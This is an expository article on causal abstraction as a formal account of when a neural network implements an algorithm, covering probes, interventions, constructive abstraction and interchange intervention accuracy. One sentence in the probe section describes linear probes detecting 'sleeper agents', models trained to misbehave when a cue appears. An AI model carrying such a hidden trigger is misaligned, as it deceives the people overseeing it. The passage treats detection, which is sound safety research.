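# Causal abstraction as a formal language for claims about neural network internals

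## Algorithms and neural networks as causal models

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal description of a system is a faithful summary of a more detailed one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, use it to give an exact meaning to claims such as "this network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third". The detailed description is the network, and the simple one is an algorithm that a person can read. Under the theory, the network carries out the algorithm only if certain conditions hold between the two, and experiments can test those conditions.

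Anyone who has a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can compute every step from input to output, record every intermediate value and overwrite any of them. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) points out that unobservable variables, the usual obstacle to causal inference, are not a problem here. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) says that, in an obvious sense, we already have all the low-level causal facts. A theory is still needed because knowing a long list of multiplications is not the same as knowing what procedure they carry out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it, and warns that the gap may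 widen as models grow.

We cannot identify the procedure a network uses from its behaviour alone, because many procedures compute the same function. Asked for six times seven, a child who has memorised the times table and a child who adds up six sevens both answer 42. An explanation can therefore match every output of a network and still be wrong about how the network produces them. To tell whether the explanation is correct, we need to describe both the algorithm and the network in causal terms.

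### The circuit for hierarchical equality

The standard example in this literature is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. For example, (star, star) and (circle, circle) give "yes", as do (star, circle) and (square, triangle), but (star, star) and (square, triangle) give "no".

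Psychologists have used the task for decades to test abstract thought, because it requires judging a relation between relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces a notable version to Premack in 1983. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but experimenters have not found other primates or pigeons that do. Neural networks can learn the task, although some theorists took these results as a sign that it requires symbols and that networks would fail to generalise on it. This leaves the question of how networks learn it.

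One obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. With objects of only two kinds, 0 and 1, it becomes a small circuit:

```
A1 ──┐
     ├──► B1 ──┐
A2 ──┘         │
               ├──► C
A3 ──┐         │
     ├──► B2 ──┘
A4 ──┘
```

B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise. B2 does the same for A3 and A4. C is 1, meaning "yes", if B1 equals B2.

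This circuit is a causal model. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule, called its *mechanism*, that computes its value from the values of other variables. An arrow runs from one variable to another when the second depends directly on the first, meaning that for some setting of all the remaining variables, changing the first changes the value that the second one's mechanism returns. The arrows in this circuit never form a loop, so we can run the model in a single pass by reading off the values of the variables with no arrows into them (here, the four inputs) and then applying the other mechanisms in order.

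An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its mechanism with a constant. Every other mechanism stays the same, and the model then runs as before. Setting B2 to 1 cuts the two arrows into B2. A3 and A4 keep their values, but those values no longer affect any other variable.

| A1, A2, A3, A4 | B1 | B2 | C | C after setting B2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
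| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After the intervention, C simply equals B1: the output now depends on the first pair alone. It changes in the second and fourth rows, where B2 would otherwise have been 0. Those rows also contain a state that no input could ever produce, with A3 and A4 different and B2 nonetheless at 1. That is the point of intervening. In ordinary running B2 moves in lockstep with the comparison of A3 and A4, so observation alone cannot separate the effect of B2 from the effect of the inputs. (The theory also covers broader edits, such as turning B2's mechanism into an AND gate. "Intervention" without further qualification means setting a value.)

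A second circuit in the same paper shows why this matters. It takes the same four inputs. Its variable D1 is 1 if A1 equals A2. Its variable D2 is computed directly from all four inputs and is 1 if both pairs match or both differ. C copies D2. This circuit gives the same output as the first on all sixteen possible inputs, so behavioural testing can't tell them apart, but an intervention can. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, both circuits output 0. Setting B1 to 0 in the first circuit changes C to 1, while setting D1 to 0 in the second leaves C at 0 because nothing depends on D1. Taking the variables as drawn, the claim "it checks whether the first pair matches and uses the result" is therefore true of the first circuit but false of the second, which performs the check but doesn't use the result.

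### Why a feedforward network is already a causal model

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of *layers*, each made up of units, or neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and applies a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A neuron's output on a given input is its *activation*, and a layer's activations form a vector. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations still depend on the input.

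So the network meets the definition of a causal model as it stands. Its variables are its activations, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums and non-linear functions that compute them. The arrows run only forwards, and running the model is a forward pass. This model includes everything that affects the output, whereas an economist's causal model of inflation is a hypothesis about the economy and may leave out something important.

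Geiger and colleagues build a thirteen-variable network by hand for hierarchical equality: four inputs X1 to X4, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output Y. The first hidden layer computes

ReLU(X1 − X2), ReLU(X2 − X1), ReLU(X3 − X4), ReLU(X4 − X3).

The first two numbers are both zero exactly when the first pair matches, and their sum is the size of the difference between X1 and X2. Call that sum p, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair q. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output is

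Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q),

and a value of zero counts as "yes". If both pairs match, p and q are zero and so is Y. If both differ, p and q are 1, the sum inside the brackets is −1.98, and ReLU turns it into zero. If only one pair differs, Y is 0.01, which means "no".

Interventions work here as they did in the circuit. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first hidden layer has activations 0, 0, 0, 1, and Y is 0.01. If we set the fourth neuron in that layer to 0 and run the remaining layers, Y drops to 0 and the answer changes from "no" to "yes", just as C did on this input when we set B2 to 1. One such agreement is only suggestive, because the formal criterion requires agreement on every matched intervention.

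It is easy to see what the hand-built network does because somebody designed it to implement the algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports experiments on a three-layer ReLU network trained on the same task. Geiger and colleagues say that looking at the weights of such a trained network provides no insight into whether it implements the tree-shaped algorithm. This difficulty arises even in a toy example whose task can be stated in a sentence.

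### Probes: present is not the same as used

The obvious next step is to look for B1 among the activations. Researchers have long done this kind of search with a *probe*. They run the network on many labelled inputs, record the activations at some layer, and train a small separate classifier to predict the label from those activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the layer contains information about the label.

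A probe can recover information that the network does not use. In the second circuit above, a probe on D1 would recover "the first pair matches" without error, even though D1 affects nothing. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues describe a network that adds three integers i, j and k. One neuron computes i + j, another computes i + j + k, and a third holds k, with output weights of 0, 1 and 0. A probe finds i + j perfectly encoded in the first neuron, but the output depends only on the second, so overwriting the first with any number leaves the answer unchanged. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the probe that the network computes i + j first and then adds k.

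Trained networks behave like this too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from one such model with about 82% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did no better on a comparison model whose training data mixed the tenses. This was partly because the models began from pretrained word vectors that already carried information about tense. With random initial vectors, accuracy for that type of model fell to about 60%, still above chance. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT and measured the damage to its word predictions. Probe accuracy for a property did not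 correlate with how much the task depended on that property.

A researcher who relies on probes alone can also look for a mechanism in the wrong layers. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image model they had trained to count objects. In the final layers, probes decoded the total count with over 90% accuracy from the image patches containing objects, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from a different image no longer changed the output. In the middle layers, probes found only weak evidence of the count in the same patches, but replacing the activations there could change the model's answer.

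More recent work on language models supports the same conclusion, though the evidence needs some care. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B and broke the model's activations into thousands of candidate features. Only about 12% of the features that the probe weighted most heavily were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting 16 features from this overlap flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for 16 random features. Across five repetitions with different samples, the gap between the first two groups was narrower, at about 10.5% against 6%, but the order stayed the same.

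Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six models of the Pythia family through eight stages of training. A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest stage in every model. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction made no detectable difference to the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, and made the answer worse in four of the other five. This is evidence against assuming that a probe's direction can be used to control behaviour. It does not settle whether the models use the variable in some other form, because Xun deliberately chose the simplest possible intervention, at a single site, and a direction that works well for reading a variable may work badly for changing it.

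Probes are still useful for detection. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which simple linear probes separated the triggered from the untriggered behaviour of "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a particular cue appears, with a score above 99% on a standard measure of detection. An alarm needs only a reliable signal, whether or not the model uses it. But a probe alone cannot test a claim about procedure, such as "The network computes B1 and then compares it with B2", because that is a claim about what would happen if B1 were different, and a probe does not change B1.

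### Where the theory came from

The mathematics of causal abstraction predates its use on neural networks. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues asked when two causal models with different levels of detail can both be right about the same system. For example, a gas can be modelled by its molecules, some 10²² per litre, or by its temperature and pressure. Their answer, the exact transformation, requires corresponding interventions to have matching effects in the two models. Their example of a failure is a model in which total cholesterol affects heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, one of which raises the risk of heart disease while the other lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the risk, so setting total cholesterol to a given level has no definite effect. Beckers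 and Halpern gave examples suggesting that exact transformation was still too flexible, as *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) recounts, and their *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) develops a series of stricter definitions, ending with constructive abstraction. They also noted that abstraction could be useful for explainable AI, where a causal model is often available but too complicated for anyone to understand. From 2020, Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks, first with an experimental technique called the interchange intervention, and then in the 2021 paper with constructive abstraction as the claim that the experiments were meant to test.

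## When a network counts as implementing an algorithm

Changing one neuron in the hand-built network had the same effect on the answer as changing B2 in the circuit. A definition of implementation must specify which network states correspond to which algorithm states, which interventions correspond, and how many of those interventions must have matching effects.

### Exact transformation

Let L be the network (the low-level model) and H the algorithm (the high-level model). Two maps connect them. The *state map* τ (tau) takes a complete state of the network, with a value for every variable, and returns a complete state of the algorithm. The *intervention map* ω (omega) takes an intervention on the network and returns an intervention on the algorithm. Write L_i for the network under intervention i, and Run(L_i) for the complete state that results from running it. The algorithm is an *exact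 transformation* of the network under τ and ω if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, we can intervene on the network, run it and translate the final state, or we can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same place.

```
intervention i      ── run the network ──►    network state
      │                                             │
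      ω                                             τ
      ▼                                             ▼
intervention ω(i)   ── run the algorithm ──►  algorithm state
```

Supplying an input counts as an intervention here because it sets the input variables. The equation therefore covers ordinary runs as well as runs in which we override an internal variable.

Both maps may be partial, so some network states and interventions can have no translation. But every state of the algorithm, and every intervention on it that we want to reason about, needs at least one counterpart in the network. The intervention map must also preserve order. If one network intervention extends another by fixing further variables, its translation must extend the other's translation.

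Rubenstein and colleagues show what happens without the last condition. Suppose that X1 is always 1 unless we override it, and that the high-level variable Y1 stands for X1 + X2. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum 1, so we translate it as "set Y1 to 1". Setting both X1 and X2 to 0 becomes "set Y1 to 0". In the low-level model we can do the first and then go on to the second by fixing one more variable. In the high-level model the second contradicts the first. The effects match in each case, but anyone planning a sequence of interventions with the high-level model would go wrong. (Their version compares probability distributions over states. In a network without randomness we can compare the states themselves.)

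### Alignment and constructive abstraction

Exact transformation puts few limits on τ, so the value of B1 could depend on every neuron in the network. A claim such as "these two neurons compute whether the first pair matches" is more specific because it assigns B1 to particular neurons. An *alignment* makes such an assignment for every variable of the algorithm. It divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, with one non-empty group for each variable of the algorithm and a leftover group, possibly empty, for network variables that have no counterpart. For each variable of the algorithm, it also gives a map π (pi) from the values of the group to the values of the variable.

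The alignment determines both τ and ω. To translate a state, we apply each π to its group and drop the variables that are in no group. To translate an intervention, which must set whole groups, we apply the same maps to the values it sets. The algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the network under that alignment if the resulting τ and ω form an exact transformation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system, possibly after an invertible re-description of the system's variables, such as a rotation. They leave open which re-descriptions to permit. They also stress that constructive abstraction relates two mathematical objects, so one must propose a causal model of a brain before saying that the brain implements an algorithm.

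### The thirteen-variable network in full

The hand-built network for hierarchical equality needs no re-description, and it is small enough to check completely. Call the neurons of its first hidden layer H1 to H4 and those of its second G1 to G4. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as a row of numbers, multiplies the row by a matrix of weights, and applies ReLU. The matrices are:

```
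W1 =   1  -1   0   0      W2 =   1  -1   1   0      W3 =    1
      -1   1   0   0             1  -1   1   0              1
       0   0   1  -1            -1   1   0   1          -0.99
       0   0  -1   1            -1   1   0   1          -0.99
```

Each column holds the weights into one neuron. The first column of W1, for example, gives H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2).

The last two output weights have to be negative. With +0.99 in their place, an input whose pairs both differ would give Y = 1.98, which counts as "no", although the correct answer is "yes". The larger version of this network in *Causal Abstraction* has −(1 − ε) in these positions, where ε is a small positive number. The ε is needed because with weights of exactly −1, an input with one matching and one differing pair would give Y = 0, and the network would answer "yes" to everything.

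The alignment is as follows.

| Variable of the algorithm | Group in the network | Map from the group to the variable |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | X1, X2, X3, X4 (one each) | the same value |
| B1 | H1 and H2 | 1 if the two activations are equal, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | H3 and H4 | 1 if the two activations are equal, otherwise 0 |
| C | Y | 1 if Y is zero or less, otherwise 0 |
| none | G1, G2, G3, G4 | no map: these are the leftovers |

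In an ordinary run on the input (0, 1, 1, 1), the first hidden layer is (0, 1, 0, 0), the second is (1, 0, 1, 0), and Y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. These values translate to B1 = 0 because H1 and H2 differ, B2 = 1 because H3 and H4 are equal, and C = 0. The circuit gives the same values on this input.

We now set H3 and H4 to 1 and 0 and run the rest of the network. This intervention translates to setting B2 to 0.

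| | H1 to H4 | G1 to G4 | Y | Translated B1, B2, C | Circuit's B1, B2, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| H3, H4 set to 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The answer changes from "no" to "yes" in both models, and the translated states agree on every variable.

A matched intervention on B2 has to set both neurons in its group, H3 and H4, so setting H4 alone would not count. The earlier example set only H4 to 0, but it worked because H3 was already 0, which left both at 0.

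"Exact" means that every matched intervention must agree. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, H1 and H2 can take only three pairs of values: (0, 0) when the first pair of inputs matches, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) when it differs. The same goes for H3 and H4. For each of the sixteen inputs, we can leave either group alone or set it to one of its three pairs of values, giving 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 runs. The rest of the network depends on the groups only through the sums p = H1 + H2 and q = H3 + H4, each of which is 0 or 1. We already know that Y is 0 when these sums are equal and 0.01 when they differ. So the network outputs "yes" exactly when B1 equals B2, whatever values we set, and all 256 runs agree with the circuit. Setting Y as well adds no further test, since that just fixes C.

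The maps have to be undefined outside the values that some input can produce. No input makes H1 and H2 both 1, because one is ReLU(X1 − X2) and the other is ReLU(X2 − X1). If we force them both to 1 while the second pair matches, the map in the table returns B1 = 1 because the two activations are equal, and the circuit outputs "yes". But the network gives Y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "no". Large values also produce wrong answers. With H1 at 200, H2 at 0 and a second pair that differs, Y is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that constructive abstraction in their formulation concerns interventions that stay within what happens in the model on its inputs. A claim of implementation is therefore relative to a set of inputs, and this network would stop implementing the circuit if its inputs were in the hundreds.

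The number of interventions grows quickly. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* handles three shapes instead of two values, so it has 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Geiger and colleagues count 81² (6,561) interventions that set one of the two intermediate variables to a value taken from another input, and 81³ (531,441) that set both. They checked the match by computer, but no one could run the full set for a language model.

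Under the exact definition, even one error also stops a network from implementing an algorithm. For example, a network might follow the circuit except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. Strictly, it implements a variant of the circuit whose rule for B2 includes that mistake. But as Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, it is natural to say that the network *misrepresents* that pair, and this makes sense only if the original circuit is the right description. Partly for this reason, researchers who study trained networks use graded versions of the definition, which measure how often the network and the algorithm agree.

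### Ignoring variables, merging variables, merging values

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment breaks down into three operations, which they call marginalisation, variable merge and value merge. In the thirteen-variable network they look like this:

1. We ignore G1 to G4. The output now depends directly on the first hidden layer, through the sums p and q.
2. We merge H1 and H2 into one variable whose values are pairs of numbers, and do the same for H3 and H4.
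3. We merge values. The pairs 1, 0 and 0, 1 become the single value "different", and 0, 0 becomes "same". On the output, 0 becomes "yes" and 0.01 becomes "no".

The match most easily fails at the third step, because merging values discards distinctions that later mechanisms may use. For example, the same paper describes a small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. Three neurons compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) and x1 + x2, and the output is half of their total. Geiger and colleagues ignore the third neuron, merge the first two, and then merge the values of the resulting variable into 1 if x1 is at least as large as x2 and 0 otherwise. The rule for the output becomes "return x1 if the variable is 1, and x2 if it is 0".

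That rule is right on every ordinary run. The authors present it as a constructive abstraction of the network, but it fails their own definition. Take the input 2, 5 and set the first two neurons to 3 and 0, the values they would have on the input 4, 1. The network's output is half of 3 + 0 + 7, which is 5. The merged variable is now 1, so the simple rule returns x1, which is 2. If we set the neurons to 1 and 0 instead, the merged variable is still 1, but the network's output is 4. "Set the variable to 1" has no definite effect, just as setting total cholesterol had no definite effect on heart disease. The output depends on the size of the difference, and the merge kept only its direction. In the equality network the same kind of merge succeeds because 1, 0 and 0, 1 have identical effects on everything downstream. (Whether "same" and "different" are the right values to end up with is a separate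 matter, which concerns the choice of concepts.)

We can also apply the operations one after another. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that composing two exact transformations gives another exact transformation. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with several correct models of bubble sort, an algorithm that repeatedly passes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. The most detailed model has variables for each comparison, for the value that is moving along the list, and for the state of the list after each pass. Ignoring the first two kinds leaves a model of how the list changes from pass to pass. If we then merge all the later states of each position and keep only the final value, the model contains only the original list and the sorted one.

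A network can implement several algorithms at once, at different levels of detail, so showing that it implements one does not rule out the others. An explanation that passes the test may still be too coarse to be interesting.

### Behaviour, simulation and correlation

The coarsest model has only inputs and an output. If we ignore B1 and B2 in the equality circuit, we get a model that maps inputs A1 through A4 directly to the answer. This model is a constructive abstraction of a network if the two agree on every input, since the model has no intermediate variables to intervene on. Identical behaviour is therefore the weakest special case of constructive abstraction.

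The second circuit from the previous section, in which D1 checks the first pair and D2 computes the whole answer from the inputs, behaves the same as the first circuit. But the first circuit is not a constructive abstraction of it under any alignment. Once inputs are matched to inputs and output to output, only D1 and D2 remain to match with B1 and B2. One of those two variables must be matched with D1, which has no effect on the output, but in the first circuit both B1 and B2 affect the output.

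A harder case is simulation, in which every run of one system translates, state by state, into a run of the other. Early philosophical accounts of computation, such as Putnam's from 1967, required roughly this. They required a mapping from the states of a physical system to those of a computational model, under which the system's transitions mirror the model's. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find. Chalmers answered them by requiring the system to have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard see their account as related to his but more precise.

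The second circuit shows why mirroring is not enough. Let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise. This maps every ordinary run of the second circuit, on all sixteen inputs, to a correct run of the first, including the intermediate values. But setting D1 still has no effect on the output, whereas setting B1 in the first circuit can change the answer. The second circuit therefore simulates the first but does not implement it, at least as long as we keep D1 and D2 as its variables. It passes the test for implementation if we may re-describe it in terms of B1 and B2 and count more complicated edits as interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether we would want to say that it implements the algorithm in that case.

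Correlation is weaker still, as the neuron G3 in the thirteen-variable network illustrates. G3 holds p, so on every input it is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it doesn't. A probe could therefore read B1 from it without error. Unlike D1, G3 also affects the output. Suppose that we assign B1 to G3. On the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair differs, the second matches, and Y is 0.01. Setting G3 to 0 should have the effect of setting B1 to 1, which changes the circuit's answer to "yes". Instead Y rises to 1 and the answer is still "no", because G1 also carries information about the first pair and the intervention left it unchanged. So G3 doesn't have the effect that B1 should have, even though it correlates perfectly with B1.

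### How the definition became stricter

Exact transformation is too weak a criterion on its own because unrelated models can satisfy it, as Beckers and Halpern show in *Abstracting Causal Models*. For any two causal models, suppose that no interventions are permitted and that each model always runs in one fixed setting. Let τ map every state of the first model to the only state the second ever reaches, and define a map in the other direction the same way. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other.

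Their first repair addresses the assumption about settings by requiring a *uniform transformation*, one that works for every probability distribution over the low-level model's background conditions. This excludes the trick above but allows another. In one model, X1 causes X2, which copies its value. In the other, X1 and X2 are independent. We permit only interventions that set X1 in the first model, and only those that set both variables to the same value in the second. If we translate "set X1 to 1" as "set both to 1", each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although they disagree about whether X1 causes X2.

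The problem comes from choosing the intervention map ω separately from the state map τ. In a *τ-abstraction*, τ determines ω. A low-level intervention translates into a high-level one only if τ maps the states that the first leaves possible onto exactly those that the second leaves possible. τ must also map at least one low-level state to every high-level state. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a further example of the weakness these conditions are meant to fix, in which a transformation remains exact after a causal link is deleted from the high-level model, as long as the permitted interventions stay the same. A later framework, in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), starts from probabilities instead of mechanisms, but it also uses a single map to determine how both states and interventions translate.

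A *strong* τ-abstraction requires a low-level counterpart for every possible high-level intervention, not just for a chosen set. Beckers and Halpern show with an example from physics that this requirement can be too strict. The low-level variables are an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level ones are its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass translates into "do nothing" at the high level, because suitable velocities and heights could still produce any combination of energies. But setting the mass does change the energies. The energy model is still a reasonable τ-abstraction if we permit only interventions that set velocity, height and mass together.

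Constructive abstraction, the strictest notion in their series, also requires the groups to be separate. The energy example could not meet that condition either, because mass contributes to both energies. The condition matters for neural networks because training tends to produce neurons that contribute to several variables at once. Geiger and colleagues call the inability to handle overlapping groups a shortcoming of the earlier theory and introduced the re-description step to overcome it.

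Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice. They also conjectured that every strong τ-abstraction is constructive, perhaps given a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive. Since Beckers and Halpern never stated those conditions, it is unclear whether these examples refute the conjecture or only show that it needs the conditions.

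### The category-theoretic version of 2026

By 2026 the field had a family of related definitions and, according to Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, no agreement on which one suits which situation. They restate the family in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies processes and the ways in which they combine. Their basic object is a *query*, a question that we can put to a model, such as "what is the output on this input if we set B2?" Each query corresponds to a process Q with inputs and outputs, and one equation covers all the definitions:

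τ ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ

The symbol ∘ means "after". Running the network's query and then translating the result must give the same result as translating the inputs and then running the algorithm's query. Different choices of queries give exact transformation, constructive abstraction and the versions with re-described variables.

The restatement also reverses the usual direction of translation. Earlier definitions mostly map a specific intervention on the network, such as "set H3 and H4 to 1 and 0", up to an intervention on the algorithm, such as "set B2 to 0". Several network interventions can map to the same algorithm intervention, so "set H3 and H4 to 0 and 1" also maps to "set B2 to 0". Lorenz and Tull argue that the more fundamental map goes down from the algorithm to the network and relates interventions whose values are not yet specified, so "set B2" maps to "set H3 and H4". They prove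 that a downward abstraction yields an upward one when we fill in particular values. The downward direction fits how researchers state hypotheses, since they begin with a variable in the algorithm and say where in the network to find it.

Lorenz and Tull's *mechanism-level* abstraction sets a higher standard than constructive abstraction, which compares the results of whole runs. The mechanism-level version also requires each rule of the algorithm to have its own part of the network that computes the same result once we translate the inputs and outputs. In the thirteen-variable network, the part for B1 would be H1 and H2, and the part for C would be G1 to G4 together with Y. Lorenz and Tull characterise the stronger relation through conditions on how the alignment divides up the low-level variables, but leave for future work how often typical abstractions satisfy these conditions. They also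 extend the definitions to quantum circuits, so that a classical algorithm can serve as the high-level model of a quantum one.

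## Swapping internal values between inputs to test the match

We could check the thirteen-variable network completely because we knew what every value of H1 and H2 meant. For a trained network, nobody has written down the maps from activations to the algorithm's values. Researchers avoid needing these maps by using the *interchange intervention*, which sets an internal variable to the value it takes on a different input. The input that the network is processing is the *base*, and the input that supplies the value is the *source*.

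### One swap, step by step

To test whether H1 and H2 in the hand-built network play the role of B1, the comparison of the first pair, we take (0, 0, 1, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 1, 1) as the source. Each has one matching pair and one differing pair, so the correct answer to both is "no".

1. We run the network on the source and store the values of H1 and H2, which are 1 and 0.
2. We run the network on the base. H1 and H2 would normally both be 0 here, but we overwrite them with the stored 1 and 0. H3 and H4 keep their base values, which are also 1 and 0. The remaining layers then give Y = 0, which means "yes".
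3. We do the same in the algorithm. On the source, B1 is 0, so we run the algorithm on the base with B1 set to 0. B2 is 0 on the base anyway, so B1 equals B2 and C is 1, meaning "yes".
4. We compare the two outputs, and they agree.

Neither input gives the answer "yes" by itself, so the network could not have passed this test by ignoring the swap or by copying the source's answer.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives a numerical example. A network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one of its neurons holds the sum of the first two. The base input 1, 3, 5 adds up to 9, and the source input 4, 5, 6 adds up to 15. If we replace the base's first sum with the source's, which is 4 + 5 = 9, the algorithm returns 9 + 5 = 14. If the network returned 9 after we replaced the neuron's value with its value on the source, the swap would have had no effect, while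 15 would suggest that the neuron carries the whole total.

The procedure is the same for a language model, except that the inputs are prompts and the variables are dimensions of the model's hidden vectors. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the term *counterfactual label* for the output that the algorithm gives after the swap. If the language model gives the same output, that is one piece of evidence for the hypothesis.

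### Why the values come from real runs

When we swap in the values of H1 and H2 from a source input, we can work out what they mean by running the algorithm on the same input. If the algorithm has B1 = 0 on the source, then whatever values H1 and H2 have there must stand for B1 = 0. Geiger and colleagues build the alignment's maps in exactly this way. If we set H1 and H2 to arbitrary numbers instead, we would have to know what those numbers mean, and we could choose an impossible setting such as H1 = H2 = 1.

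The construction fails if two inputs produce the same activations but give the algorithm's variable different values. No consistent map then exists, so the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under the proposed alignment.

Many experiments instead use *ablation*, in which researchers replace activations with zeros, their average over many inputs, or noisy versions of themselves, and see what the network can no longer do. This can show that a component matters, but the result is harder to interpret than the result of a swap. In the hand-built network, setting H1 and H2 to zero has the same effect as giving the network a matching first pair, so it doesn't remove the information about that pair. In another network, zeros might not correspond to anything.

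Swaps can also use several sources, for example one for B1 and another for B2. A *recursive* interchange intervention takes the stored value from a run in which we had already made a swap. Using this to test a particular connection is called *path patching*. With (1, 0, 0, 0) as the base and (0, 0, 0, 0) as the source, swapping H1 and H2 changes the hand-built network's answer from "no" to "yes". To test whether the effect travels through G3, we record G3 during that swapped run, where it is 0, and insert only this value into a fresh run on the base. The answer stays at "no". Doing the same with G1 changes it to "yes". So for this pair of inputs, the connection through G1 is enough to change the answer, but the one through G3 is not.

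### Interchange intervention accuracy

One successful swap proves little, so researchers run many and report the share that agree. This is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA. In the notation of the exact definition,

IIA = E_{i ∼ P} [ 1{ Out(τ(Run(L_i))) = Out(Run(H_ω(i))) } ].

Here i is an interchange intervention together with its base input, and P is the distribution we draw it from. Out gives the value of the output variable. The term 1{…} is 1 if the equation inside the braces holds and 0 if it doesn't, and E takes the average. If we use every pair of base and source once, IIA is the fraction of pairs for which the equation holds. If the base and the source are always the same input, each swap puts back the value that was already there, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

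For a large model, we can only estimate IIA from a sample of swaps, but a statistical certificate can bound the estimate's likely error.

### The copying circuit

A network can have perfect accuracy and a low IIA. In one such circuit, D1 compares the first pair, but C copies D2, which holds the whole answer. We test the claim that D1 plays the role of B1.

With two possible values per object there are 16 inputs, and therefore 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source. Swapping D1 never changes the circuit's output, because nothing depends on D1, so the circuit always gives the correct answer for the base. The algorithm's answer does depend on the swap. It compares the source's value of B1 with the base's value of B2. The two outputs therefore agree exactly when the source and the base have the same value of B1. The first pair matches in 8 of the 16 inputs and differs in the other 8, which gives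 these counts:

| | Source's first pair matches | Source's first pair differs |
|---|---|---|
| Base's first pair matches | 64 pairs, all agree | 64 pairs, none agree |
| Base's first pair differs | 64 pairs, none agree | 64 pairs, all agree |

So 128 of the 256 pairs agree, and IIA is 50%, the same as chance. The trained networks in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* also score about 0.50 on this task at sites where alignment fails, and up to 1.00 where it succeeds.

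A useless alignment can score above or below 50%, depending on the inputs and how we pair them. If the objects come in three shapes, the first two match in only 27 of the 81 inputs. Source and base then have the same value of B1 in 27² + 54² = 3,645 of the 6,561 pairs, and the same inert variable scores about 56%. It would score 100% if we drew only pairs that agree on B1, and 0% if we drew only pairs that disagree. An IIA therefore means little unless we also know which swaps were used and what an inert site would have scored on them.

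This result also depends on treating D1 and D2 as the circuit's variables, since the copying circuit passes under at least one alignment map.

Another weakness of IIA is that it compares only outputs. Suppose we add to the algorithm a variable B3 that checks whether A1 equals A3 and affects nothing, and we assign B3 to D1. Swapping either variable leaves the output unchanged, so IIA is 100% even though D1 compares A1 with A2, not A3. This alignment fails the exact definition, which also compares internal variables. A perfect IIA is therefore weaker evidence for parts of an algorithm that have little influence on the output.

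### Average agreement and worst-case agreement

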